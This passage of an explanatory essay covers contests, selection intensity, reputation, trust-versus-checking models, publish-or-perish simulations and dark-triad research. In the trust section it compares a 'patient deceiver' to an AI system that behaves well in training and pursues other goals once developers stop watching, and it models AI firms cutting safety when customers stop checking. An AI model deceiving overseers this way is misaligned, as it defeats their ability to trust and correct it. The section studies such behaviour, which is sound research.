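With four applicants, a weak one has a 73% chance of facing no strong rival, and it concedes. With five, the chance falls to 66%, low enough for it to challenge. Beyond that, extra applicants don't improve the selection. The contest is still much better than hiring at random, which would find a strong applicant 10% of the time, but it can't find the able few in a large pool. Fang and Noe prove that adding applicants from a less promising group than the first ones makes the outcome strictly worse.

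The result is very different if contestants don't choose their risk. As Fang and Noe report, the economist Dmitry Ryvkin proved in 2010 that if each score is ability plus random noise with the same distribution for everyone, adding contestants always raises the winner's expected ability. A larger pool contains more able agents, and the weak can't respond by gambling. Which result applies depends on how freely contestants can change their risk. Competing fund managers can do so far more freely than students taking an exam with set questions.

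People respond to a larger field roughly as these models assume. In *Winning ways*, Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024) gave participants a graphical tool for building almost any spread of scores around a fixed average. When the researchers added contestants but no prizes, participants chose wider spreads, with more weight on rare high scores. The model also predicted wider spreads when contestants and prizes increased in proportion, but the experiment found no evidence of this. All the contestants had the same average, so the experiment tested how people gamble, not whether the winners were more able.

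### Why promoting more people can help

An employer that cannot stop its staff from gambling may be able to make gambling less attractive. Fang and Noe consider a firm with eight employees, each equally likely to be strong or weak, where the strong average twice as much as the weak. The firm gains 1 for each strong employee it promotes and loses 1 for each weak one. These are the expected results:

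| Promotions | Strong promoted | Weak promoted | Firm's gain | Firm's gain if the strong always won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.91 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 2.63 |
| 6 | 3.96 | 2.04 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 7 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If strong employees always won, the firm should promote four people, the number of strong employees it expects to have. But with five or fewer promotions, weak employees challenge the strong ones. With six, weak employees concede to the strong because they have a good enough chance of promotion by beating each other. The sixth promotion goes to a weak employee about 85% of the time, but it still benefits the firm because weak employees stop taking places from strong ones.

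This advice depends on how harmful a bad promotion is. If each weak employee lost the firm 2 instead of 1, the firm would on average gain nothing with one to five promotions and would lose a little with six. Fang and Noe find more generally that if able candidates are rare enough or only slightly better than the rest, the firm should not hold such a contest, however many candidates it has. The winners would be more likely to be weak than strong, and offering fewer promotions would not improve their quality.

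A firm can also discourage gambling without changing the number of places. It can treat all scores above some limit as equal, as an exam does with full marks, or approve more candidates than it needs and choose among them by lot, as the psychologist Barry Schwartz proposed for admission to elite universities. Both methods leave the share of strong winners unchanged, as long as the limit is no lower than the strong average and the contest remains competitive enough for the weak to challenge the strong. They also reduce the risks that contestants take, which matters when others bear the losses.

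Contestants can often raise their average by working harder, and Fang and Noe's main results still hold when they add this possibility. The gap between strong and weak then depends on how steeply the required effort rises with the average. If strong contestants need a quarter of the effort to reach the same average, and effort rises with the square of the average, they average four times as much as the weak when the weak challenge. If effort rises with the cube, they average only twice as much. A steeper rise therefore hides differences in ability and encourages the weak to challenge.

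Firms also hold contests to make people work. According to *Choosing Your Own Luck* (2025), when contestants choose both effort and risk, giving the whole prize to the top performer maximises expected effort for many kinds of effort cost. A firm might therefore get the most work from its staff with a contest that is poor at identifying the most able.

### Inheriting a taste for risk

Gamblers can also become common without anyone choosing to gamble. *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) models a very large population in which each agent inherits one way of playing from its parent. In every generation, agents meet in random groups of equal size, and the offspring of the agent with the best result in each group replace the whole group.

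In small groups, whether gamblers do well in such a contest depends on how often their gamble wins, because a big win counts no more than a narrow one. Suppose a cautious agent always scores 1. One kind of gambler scores 1.5 two thirds of the time and zero otherwise, and a second kind scores 2.5 one third of the time and 0.25 otherwise. All three average 1. In groups of two, the first kind of gambler beats cautious agents two thirds of the time and takes over. The second kind loses to them two thirds of the time and dies out, even though its top score is higher.

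Larger groups change this. In groups of five, a lone gambler of the second kind wins a third of its contests against four cautious agents, more than its fair share of a fifth. Even when four of the five are gamblers, together they win slightly more than four fifths of the contests, so they take over. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that in large enough groups, selection favours whichever way of playing has the best chance of very high scores. They call this tail dominance.

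Even a generally better way of playing may have almost no advantage when the whole population competes in a single contest. Suppose able agents score 1 or 2 with equal probability, while less able agents score 0 or 2 with equal probability. If agents compete in separate groups, the able eventually take over because in some groups nobody scores 2. In one huge contest, somebody almost always scores 2, and one top scorer, chosen at random, becomes the parent of the entire next generation. If offspring occasionally mutate into the other type, the population switches between able and less able, spending about half its time as each. The able take over in a single contest if they can sometimes reach a score that the others never can.

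Dekel and Scotchmer suggest that contests of this kind among our ancestors might explain why men, on average, take more risks than women. They call their evidence indirect at best. It consists mostly of studies of sex differences, hormones and mating in other mammals, and none of these studies shows that such contests caused the difference.

### Boldness against ability in the laboratory

People also differ in how much uncertainty they will accept for a prize. In *The Contest Winner* (Sahm, 2010), two contestants buy lottery tickets for one prize, and the more able one gets more tickets for the same money. Boldness is also an advantage, because a cautious contestant usually spends less on a prize they may not get. Sahm shows that a less able but bolder contestant can be the favourite if the difference in caution, measured as a ratio, is greater than the difference in ability, and if the prize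 is large. The prize must be large because caution matters little when the stakes are small.

Christoph March and Marco Sahm tested whether fiercer competition picks more able agents with 192 participants in *Contests as Selection Mechanisms* (2018). They first measured caution by asking each person to choose ten times between a safe sum and a lottery. Participants then played 30 contests with changing partners, first for a prize of 200 points and later for 1,000. In half the sessions, one player in each pair got twice as many tickets per point as the other. Players knew their opponent's ability and number of safe choices.

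Ability affected the chance of winning far more than boldness did. With the smaller prize, the bolder player's chance of winning was about 21 percentage points lower when they were less able than their opponent, and about 24 points higher when they were more able, than when both were equally able. Boldness partly made up for low ability, but the bolder and less able player never became the favourite, even with the larger prize. March and Sahm note that a still larger prize might have changed this. Boldness in this experiment meant spending more on a fixed lottery. Participants could not create a gamble with a small chance of an enormous score, which is how weaker players challenge stronger ones in Fang and Noe's model.

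### How closely selection follows payoffs

Competition can also become fiercer without any new rivals if payoffs have more influence on who is copied. Researchers call this the intensity of selection. Traulsen and colleagues (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, introduced a simple way to model it. Two random members of a population compare payoffs, and the first adopts the second's strategy with probability

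1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the second agent's payoff minus the first's and β is the intensity of selection. If β is zero, copying is a coin toss. If β is extremely large, agents always copy the better-paid strategy and never the worse-paid one. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) points out that multiplying all payoffs by some number has the same effect as multiplying β by it. Bigger rewards and a stricter selector are therefore equivalent in this model.

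Suppose one mutant appears in a population of N agents and always earns Δ more than the others. When a mutant and an ordinary agent compare payoffs, the number of mutants is e^(βΔ) times as likely to rise as to fall. The probability that the mutant's strategy eventually takes over the whole population is

(1 − e^(−βΔ))/(1 − e^(−NβΔ)).

For a population of 100, this gives:

| Intensity β | Takeover probability if the mutant earns 0.1 more | Takeover probability if it earns 0.1 less |
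|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.000005 |
| 10 | 0.63 | practically 0 |

When the intensity of competition is low, outcomes depend almost entirely on luck, and a better strategy usually disappears. Even at an intensity of 10, it fails 37% of the time, mostly because it dies out while only a few agents have it.

The formula depends on how much more a mutant earns than its rivals, not on how it earns it. Suppose an honest mutant earns 0.2 more than its rivals by doing better work, but they gain 0.3 by deceiving customers. The mutant then earns 0.1 less overall. It still has a 0.6% chance of taking over by luck at a selection intensity of 0.1, but only about five in a million at an intensity of 1. If deception brought the rivals only 0.1, the mutant would earn 0.1 more overall, and the same increase in intensity would raise its chance from 1.6% to 9.5%.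 Stronger selection favors whatever is rewarded, so it helps more able agents only if their ability makes them earn more overall.

These numbers apply when the payoff difference stays the same as the mutant spreads. When rare strategies do better than common ones, as with the cooperators and deceivers that settle at half each, stronger selection can preserve the mixture. According to the review *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008), the time until one strategy takes over then grows exponentially with both population size and selection intensity.

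Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, compared the two extremes of intensity in an experiment with 336 people. In each round, four participants received 100 points each and invested as much as they liked in a contest for another 100 points, which the experimenters divided in proportion to the investments. After each round there was a 10% chance that a newcomer would replace one of the four. In one version the newcomer replaced the lowest earner of that round, and in the other a participant chosen at random.

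In theory, removing the lowest earner makes people too aggressive. Players who care only about their own earnings should invest 18.75 each, which leaves everyone with 106.25. If one player invests 25 instead, that player's payoff falls to 105.77, but the others' payoffs fall to 104.33, so that player is safer from removal. Investing 25 guarantees a player at least the average payoff of the other three. If all four invest 25, each ends up with only 100. Selection here favors lowering one's own payoff to lower others' by more, much as it favors extortion in very small populations.

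Removing the lowest earner reduced investment, the opposite of the predicted change, because people without this pressure already invested too much. After the first three replacements, investment averaged 27.7 under random removal and 25.0 when the lowest earner had to leave, and individual investments varied much less in the second case. Over the whole experiment, payoffs averaged 96.6 per round under random removal and 99.9 under removal of the lowest earner. Four of the original participants survived to the end under random removal, compared with nine when the lowest earner had to leave. The long-term survivors tended to invest close to 25, so they had learned to avoid last place in this contest, which need not make them better at anything else.

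## How do trust, reputation and inspection change which agents succeed?

Stronger selection helps deceivers only if deceit pays, which depends on how often others notice it and what they do afterwards.

### What a cheat stands to lose

Suppose a seller works for the same customer each round, and the customer leaves permanently on discovering that the seller has cheated. Honest work earns the seller h a round, and cheating adds g. The customer detects cheating with probability p in each round. The seller values a payoff in the next round at D times the same payoff now, where D is a discount factor between 0 and 1. D is lower if the seller is impatient or if the relationship might end for other reasons.

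The seller's honest earnings from the next round onwards are worth hD/(1 − D) today. Cheating gains g and loses those earnings with probability p, so it pays when

g > hDp/(1 − D).

The condition is the same whether a seller cheats once or in every round. With h = 1 and D = 0.95, future rounds are worth 19 in total. Cheating is therefore profitable if it adds more than 1.9 a round when the chance of detection is 10%, or more than 0.19 when it is 1%.

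Intelligence can make a seller more or less willing to cheat. A seller able enough to earn 2 a round honestly, rather than 1, has twice as much to lose, which raises its threshold for cheating at 10% detection to 3.8. But if it is also clever enough to cut detection to 1%, the threshold drops to 0.38, and it will cheat for a smaller gain than a seller half as able that is caught 10% of the time. Ability discourages cheating only if it raises honest earnings by a larger factor than it lowers detection. A clever seller may also find more profitable ways to cheat.

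Ability can also reduce the punishment. If a caught seller can earn 1.5 a round elsewhere instead of 2, it risks only 0.5 a round, and the threshold at 10% detection falls from 3.8 to 0.95. The customer may not want to leave either, because a seller whose work is worth 9 and who steals 2 is still a better deal than an honest seller whose work is worth 6.

### Reputation among strangers

Many agents rarely meet the same partner twice, so no single partner can punish them much. Other people can punish them if they hear what happened. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, in which an agent helps those who have helped others.

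Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, modelled players who meet in random pairs. One player can pay c to give the other a benefit b. In the simplest version, players have a good image if they helped at their last opportunity and a bad one if they refused. "Discriminators" refuse only those they know to have a bad image, while defectors never help anyone. If q is the probability of knowing another player's image, discriminators can resist defectors only if

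q > c/b.

A player who refuses to help saves c now, but loses b later if the next potential helper knows about the refusal. Players must also live long enough for their image to matter. Their average lifetime must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c) rounds, where q is the fraction of images that players know. With b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is 3.5 rounds if players know 90% of images and 11 rounds if they know 60%. If they know 50% or less, no lifetime is long enough.

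Reputation therefore works better in small groups. In one set of simulations, about ten randomly chosen players observed each act. Cooperative strategies averaged 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Cooperation also came and went, much as it did among McNally and colleagues' networks, because players who helped everyone could spread by chance and let defectors return.

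Nowak and Sigmund expected such a system to encourage planning, deception and manipulation. They thought that tracking everyone's standing while improving one's own had probably done much to shape human intelligence. Like Humphrey's ratchet, this would reward both intelligence and cunning.

In Nowak and Sigmund's model, discriminators damage their own image when they refuse to help a defector, so later models use norms that also consider the recipient's reputation. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) identifies every stable norm of this kind for populations whose members make mistakes but share a single public record of reputations.

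Without a public record, mistakes about reputation can multiply. Suppose Anna refuses to help Ben. An observer who thinks Ben is a cheat will approve, while one who thinks he is honest will distrust Anna, so the two observers now disagree about Anna as well as Ben. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes how such disagreements can spread when people judge from private information.

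Gossip can bring opinions back into line, provided it is honest. Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016), in *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, took a model in which gossip did this and let some players lie about others' reputations. In their main simulations, 80% of players began as honest reporters and 80% as conditional cooperators. They ran each of four norms 1,700 times. These are the numbers of runs in which cooperation survived for 10,000 generations:

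| Norm | How it treats someone who meets a player with a bad reputation | Runs that kept cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | Good whether they help or refuse | 96 |
| Shunning | Bad whether they help or punish | 89 |
| Scoring | Good if they help, bad if they punish | 2 |
| Stern judging | Bad if they help, good if they refuse | 0 |

Honest and dishonest ways of reporting were about equally common at the end of these contests, so liars didn't win. But nothing selected for honesty either. A player neither gained nor lost by spreading a false report, so lies spread by chance and made reputations useless. Számadó and colleagues conclude that indirect reciprocity can explain human cooperation only if something also keeps reports honest.

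Cooperation may be less fragile among people than in the model. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment reported in *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure* (Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini, 2016), participants could pay to look more cooperative than they were. Overall cooperation hardly changed, but those who bought a better record profited from it.

### Choosing partners and changing names

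Agents can gain a reputation for skill as well as honesty. In McNamara and Wolf's model, ability was a disadvantage because agents could not change partners and left the work to the able one. If agents can choose their partners, many will compete for the able ones. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* lists demonstrating skill at acquiring resources as one way to attract good partners, along with being generous and resisting the temptation to cheat.

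Partner choice can also make people compete to look generous. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* describes the theory that cooperators try to outdo each other to win cooperative partners, while defectors are left without partners. Several experiments found this competition, but *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* found that participants invested no more when others could choose them than when others could only watch. The results may differ because being chosen did not guarantee any reward in that experiment.

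Agents compete only on what others can see. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (Barclay, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that agents who can easily replace their partners give more help in public but less in secret, because they have less reason to keep any one partner in good condition. *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation* (Schnell and Muthukrishna, 2024) found that reputation within a small group can undermine reputation in a larger one. For example, an employee who covers up a colleague's fraud may gain standing in the team at the firm's expense.

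A cheat can also escape its reputation by changing its name. If the seller from the first example can immediately start again under a new name, it loses nothing by getting caught, so it benefits from cheating however small the gain. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) studies this problem on the internet and finds that communities can still sustain a lot of cooperation if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members. It also proves that no other arrangement does much better when names are easy to change.

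Suppose that every new seller must work five rounds for nothing. If cheating is detected 10% of the time, a seller that earns 1 a round afterwards cheats only if it gains more than 0.43. That threshold is better than zero but far below the 1.9 that applied when the seller couldn't come back. Honest newcomers also lose five rounds of earnings, worth 4.5 of the 20 they could have earned over a whole career. The unpaid rounds therefore protect established sellers from abler newcomers as well as from cheats.

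### Trust as a decision to stop checking

Checking on a partner takes time and effort, so conditional cooperators that always check may lose out to those that eventually stop. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) defines trust as checking less often after a run of cooperation. The paper simulates 100 players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, mutual cooperation earns both players 1, mutual defection earns them nothing, and a player that defects against a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Checking what a partner did reduces a player's payoff by 0.25.

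A tit-for-tat player checks its partner's move every round. A truster also plays tit-for-tat until its partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three. It then always cooperates and checks with only probability p each round. If it discovers a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat permanently. A patient deceiver cooperates until its partner trusts it, then defects every round.

Over 50 rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 37.5 each. The formulas of Han and colleagues give these totals for trusters and the deceivers who exploit them:

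| Chance of checking after trust | Truster's payoff with another truster | Patient deceiver's payoff with a truster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 46.3 | 10.2 |
| 4% | 48.8 | 44.9 |
| 3% | 48.9 | 53.0 |

Most of the benefit of trust comes from the first reduction in checking. Cutting the checking rate from 100% to 25% saves each truster 8.8, while cutting it from 25% to 3% saves only another 2.6. But at 3%, a deceiver can defect for about 25 rounds before the truster notices, compared with four at 25%, and it earns more than the trusters do, so it can invade.

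The full simulations also included tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. Trusters did best when they checked at a moderate rate. When checking reduced payoffs only slightly, very trusting players even lowered cooperation, because they let patient deceivers thrive where tit-for-tat would have kept them out.

High stakes and short relationships also favoured deceivers. When Han and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by 1,000 but left the cost of checking unchanged, patient deceivers were by far the most common type in relationships of 20 rounds. In longer relationships, trusters could remain the most common. This may be because trusters can out-earn deceivers with a smaller share of the population when relationships last longer. At these stakes, in a population of only trusters and deceivers, trusters that check 25% of the time earn more than deceivers if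 they make up more than about 30% of the population in relationships of 20 rounds, but they need only 9% in relationships of 50.

These deceivers have an unrealistic advantage because they know exactly when their partner starts to trust them. Real deceivers would have to work out when they are trusted, which takes intelligence, and a careful partner could hide that trust. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares the patient deceiver to an AI system that behaves well in training and pursues other goals once its developers stop watching closely.

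Trust has a second benefit when partners make honest mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and cooperation can break down for many rounds. A truster that isn't checking at the time doesn't notice the mistake, so it keeps cooperating. Perret and colleagues found that trust increased cooperation most in their prisoner's dilemma when players made mistakes in 2% to 3% of their moves. But cooperation fell in that game when players who had come to trust their partners checked on them 4% of the time instead of 25%. The same reduction raised cooperation in the snowdrift game and in games where players mainly need to coordinate, both of which make defecting less tempting.

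*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to people who use AI systems and the companies that make them. In its main example, a company earns 4 each round a customer uses its system, safety work reduces that by 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe system is 0.1. If customers never check, an unsafe company earns 3.9 a round and a safe one 3.5. If customers check and leave the unsafe company after the first of ten rounds, it averages only 0.39 a round.

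When checks took little from a customer's payoff, companies in this example soon made only safe systems, even though the penalty was far too small to deter anyone by itself. When a check took 0.5, trust and safety rose and fell in cycles, as customers stopped checking safe companies, the companies cut corners, and customers became careful again. When a check took 1, the market ended with unsafe systems that hardly anyone used. Bashir and colleagues show that safety can last after customers stop checking altogether only if the penalty exceeds what the company saves by being unsafe.

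### Laboratories that publish or perish

Inspection can also make things worse if it rewards the wrong result. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated 100 laboratories that competed by publishing papers. Each laboratory inherits its methods from a successful predecessor, much as students learn from their professors, and none of them cheat.

In the model, 10% of new hypotheses are true. A laboratory's power, W, is its chance of getting a positive result when the hypothesis is true. Its effort, e, runs from 1 to 100. In each time step it starts a study with probability

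1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e,

so careful laboratories work more slowly. When a hypothesis is false, a study still supports it with probability

W/(1 + (1 − W)e),

so careful laboratories also make fewer false discoveries. Journals publish new findings only if they are positive. With power fixed at 0.8, the formulas give these results when laboratories test only new hypotheses:

| Effort | Studies per time step | Chance that a false hypothesis gets support | Papers per time step | Papers that are false |
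|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.62 | 5% | 0.08 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.76 | 20% | 0.20 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 67% | 0.68 | 88% |

A laboratory that makes the least effort publishes almost nine times as much as one with an effort of 75. It also publishes more true findings, because it runs more studies with the same statistical power, but readers can't tell which of its findings are true.

In each time step, Smaldino and McElreath picked ten simulated laboratories at random and closed the oldest. They then picked another ten and let the one with the highest accumulated payoff found a new laboratory with slightly altered methods. Average effort started at 75 and fell almost to the minimum. When Smaldino and McElreath fixed effort and let power evolve instead, the laboratories ended up finding support for every hypothesis they tested.

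These laboratories mislead others without meaning to, like the daisy that resembles a female bee fly. Intelligence also has no direct effect on which laboratories succeed. A brilliant but slow scientist would lose to a mediocre but fast one, and a brilliant scientist who cut corners would probably do best.

### What replication did and did not correct

Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat each other's studies. Journals published every replication, which was worth half as much as a new finding. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. When 25% or even 50% of each laboratory's studies had to be replications, effort fell more slowly but still ended near the minimum.

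They also ran simulations in which the replication rate started at 1% of studies and could evolve, and reported that it rose slowly to about 8% while effort collapsed. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) found that this was partly wrong. Kohrt rebuilt the model from its written description and got a different result, because a mistake in the original program made laboratories always replicate at the initial 1% rate, whatever rate they had inherited. With the mistake fixed, replication rose to nearly 100% of studies after about 730,000 time steps and then declined.

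Effort still collapsed because replications were easy to publish whatever they found, so the laboratories that did them quickly and carelessly published the most papers. Once effort was low enough, new hypotheses produced so many false positives that new research was again more rewarding than replication. Ignoring penalties, this happens when more than half of new studies are positive, which corresponds to an effort below about 3.6. The mistake could not affect the simulations with fixed replication rates. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction and kept their conclusion.

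Replication fails in the model partly because selection favors the highest-scoring laboratories, whatever the average for their type. In a simpler version without evolution, Smaldino and McElreath compared laboratories with efforts of 75 and 15. With enough replication, cutting corners became a gamble. The careful laboratories scored higher on average, but the highest scorers were careless ones that had escaped detection. For example, suppose that over 100 time steps careful laboratories publish 8 papers each and careless ones 20, at one point per paper, and that 60% of the careless ones lose 100 points for a failed replication. The careless laboratories average −40 points. But in a sample of five careful and five careless laboratories, there is a 92% chance that at least one careless laboratory escapes the penalty and gets the top score.

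It is unclear how closely real science follows this model. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of published research in the social and behavioural sciences. The studies' average chance of detecting a small effect was only 24%, and it did not improve between 1960 and 2011, despite repeated calls for larger studies. That fits their argument, but it could also reflect small budgets or poor training in statistics. They acknowledge that many committees try to judge quality and that plenty of good science survives.

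Changing what journals reward might help more than punishing mistakes. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* discusses journals that review a study's plan and promise to publish the result whatever it is. If negative results counted as much as positive ones in the model, a laboratory with minimum effort would publish 1.6 times as much as one with an effort of 75, instead of nine times. The low-effort laboratory would still have an advantage because it works faster, so rewarding care would also be necessary.

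### Speed, accuracy, independence and penalties

Institutional feedback means the information and consequences that records, audits, markets or rules supply after an agent acts. The seller from the first example shows how much its design matters. The table gives the smallest gain per round that makes constant cheating more profitable than honesty, when honest work earns 1 and D is 0.95:

| Inspection | Gain needed |
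|---|---|
| 10% detection, with immediate results and no false alarms | 1.9 |
| The same, but results arrive 20 rounds late | 0.31 |
| The same, but inspectors also wrongly condemn honest sellers in 5% of rounds | 0.49 |
| Ten independent inspectors, each with 10% detection | 12.4 |
| Ten inspectors who all rely on the same record | 1.9 |
| 1% detection, plus a fine of 171 | 1.9 |

Slow feedback favours deceivers and gamblers who can collect their earnings before their failures appear. But fast feedback favours ability only if it measures the right thing. For example, counting a researcher's papers gives quick, clear feedback, but it doesn't show the value of a discovery, which may take years to become clear.

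False alarms reduce the reward for honesty because an honest seller may lose its customer anyway. They do most harm to agents whose honest results vary a lot, such as firms that experiment, because a run of bad luck can look like cheating. Inaccurate inspection can therefore favour cautious agents over abler ones that take useful risks.

Independent judgment matters most against cunning. Ten separate inspectors have a 65% chance of catching the seller in any round, but if they all read the same false record, a seller that can fool one can fool them all. The same applies to customers who repeat each other's opinions. Independent inspectors also help an able seller, because they are less likely to all miss good work.

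Larger fines can make up for poor detection only if sellers can pay them and inspectors almost never fine honest sellers by mistake. A seller that expects to earn 20 over its whole career can't pay a fine of 171, and once it has nothing left to lose, a larger fine makes no difference. If inspectors wrongly fined honest sellers in 1% of rounds, each honest seller would lose an average of 1.71 a round, more than it earns.

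## Among people, who gets ahead?

In most of the models so far, researchers decide how able and how honest each agent is. With people, they have to measure both traits and then wait, sometimes more than ten years, to see who succeeds.

### Are clever people more manipulative?

Psychologists often use questionnaires to measure how inclined people are to exploit others, focusing on three traits they call the dark triad. Machiavellianism is a cold, calculating approach to manipulation. Narcissism is a feeling of superiority and a wish to dominate. Psychopathy is a lack of empathy and remorse, often with impulsive or antisocial behaviour.

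*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) compares two opposing hypotheses about how these traits relate to intelligence. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that clever people tend to be more exploitative, perhaps because they can avoid some of the consequences. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people tend to be more exploitative because they can't succeed in more accepted ways.

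The researchers combined results from 48 samples with 10,313 people in total, leaving out prisoners, psychiatric patients and young children. They used scores on mental ability tests as a proxy for general intelligence. The average correlations between intelligence and the three traits supported neither hypothesis. They were all between −0.05 and 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

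Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, drew on 143 studies, including many of offenders, and found similarly weak relationships:

| Trait | People | Correlation with intelligence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 34,253 | −0.075 | −0.100 to −0.050 |
| Machiavellianism | 1,901 | 0.024 | −0.022 to 0.069 |
| Narcissism | 2,634 | 0.025 | −0.013 to 0.063 |

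Psychopathy had a statistically clear but tiny negative relationship with intelligence. Someone who scores higher on psychopathy than 84% of people would have an IQ about one point below average. The relationship came from the impulsive and criminal side of psychopathy. The manipulative side, which includes superficial charm, was unrelated to intelligence.

Some other results are further from zero. Michels combined the original data from seven studies, covering 966 people, and found a correlation of −0.32 between psychopathy and intelligence, although most of the studies showed only about −0.1 separately. Michels suggests that a study can miss a relationship if its participants are too alike, but the combined figure may also reflect differences between the seven groups. In a sample of 701 people, the website Clearer Thinking found that IQ correlated −0.20 with narcissism and −0.24 with sadism,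 but only −0.02 with Machiavellianism. The best evidence that people with such traits are more intelligent comes from the review by O'Boyle and colleagues, which found a correlation of 0.08 between Machiavellianism and intelligence among students, but −0.04 among everyone else.

If these figures are right, selecting people for intelligence would barely change how manipulative they are. With a correlation of −0.075, a group with an average IQ of 130 would score only 0.15 standard deviations below average on psychopathy. Intelligence and psychopathy look nearly independent, like capability and deceptiveness in Harris's model of self-designing AI systems.

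But these questionnaires measure how willing people are to manipulate others, not how good they are at it. Michels notes that researchers often assume the two go together, with little evidence. A clever person willing to cheat may still gain much more from it than a less clever one, and Michels leaves open whether intelligence changes the effects of these traits.

### Does selfishness lead to power?

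Powerful people may be selfish because selfishness helped them rise, or because power changed them. To separate these explanations, Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (*People with disagreeable personalities … do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*, 2020) used personality questionnaires that people had filled in as students at American universities. About 14 years later, the researchers asked 457 of them how much power they had at work. In a second study, with 214 other people, they also asked 540 coworkers about the participants' power.

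Disagreeable people are more quarrelsome, cold and selfish than others, and more inclined to deceive and manipulate. Anderson and colleagues found that one standard deviation more disagreeableness went with 0.045 standard deviations more power in the first study and 0.02 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. For extraversion, the figure was about 0.25 in both studies. Disagreeableness is broader than cunning, but they also found no effect when they examined its components separately. Moderately disagreeable people did no better than those at either extreme.

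The second study suggests why selfishness made so little difference. These are the correlations between four kinds of behaviour at work, the power people had, and their personalities as students:

| Behaviour at work | Power | Earlier disagreeableness | Earlier extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimidating others | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Helping and caring about others | 0.36 | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| Building alliances and influence | 0.49 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
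| Doing the job well | 0.45 | −0.11 | 0.28 |

Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was associated with having more power, but they were also less helpful, which was associated with having less. Anderson and colleagues estimated that one standard deviation more disagreeableness added 0.11 standard deviations of power through intimidation and removed 0.16 through lower helpfulness. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the two effects may cancel out. Extraverts did more of all four behaviors, including some intimidation.

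Competent work had a much stronger link to power than intimidation did. This correlation probably overstates how much competence helps, because people may assume that a powerful colleague is good at the job. University grades, a rough proxy for intelligence, did not predict power among the 317 people in the first study whose grades were available. But as Anderson and colleagues note, the participants had all attended selective universities, which makes any benefit of ability harder to detect.

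The studies also found that disagreeable people reached powerful positions about as often as agreeable ones, which gives little evidence that organisations screen out selfish people. The first study left out self-employed people and organisations with fewer than five employees, so it doesn't show whether ruthlessness helps someone build a business from nothing.

### Getting the job and doing it well

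People who exploit others might still be better at certain kinds of work, such as investing. Ten Brinke, Kish and Keltner (2017), in *Hedge Fund Managers With Psychopathic Tendencies Make for Worse Investors*, studied 101 managers of hedge funds, which invest money for wealthy clients and institutions. They rated the managers' dark-triad traits from body language and other nonverbal behaviour in interviews, rather than from questionnaires, and compared the ratings with the managers' returns over ten years.

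Investment managers with stronger psychopathic tendencies earned less for their clients. The average return was 7.27% a year, according to Fortune (2017), and managers high in psychopathy earned 0.88 percentage points less. At these rates, $100 grows to $202 in ten years with an average manager and to $186 with a more psychopathic one. Narcissistic managers had mediocre returns that also varied more, Financial Advisor reported, so their clients took more risk without earning more.

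In *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*, O'Boyle and colleagues combined 245 samples totaling 43,907 people and found that people higher in Machiavellianism or psychopathy tended to perform worse at their jobs.

Yet a trait linked to poor performance in a job can still help people get that job. Suppose half of all candidates for fund management are skilled and half are charming, and the two qualities are unrelated. An employer hires everyone who has at least one of them. All the charming candidates then get jobs, compared with only half of the others. But only half of the charming managers are skilled, while all of the managers without charm are. In a study of managers, charm would therefore be associated with poorer results, even though it doubled a candidate's chance of getting hired.

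The hedge fund study therefore doesn't show that psychopathic people fail to get ahead. Financial Advisor mentions earlier research in which they often won promotion quickly in large organisations because they came across as confident and charming. If both findings are right, psychopathic traits help more when a manager judges people by the impression they make than when there are years of results to look at. However, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, which publishes the journal, notes that most of the hedge fund managers scored fairly low on the dark triad, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry strongly favours ruthless people.

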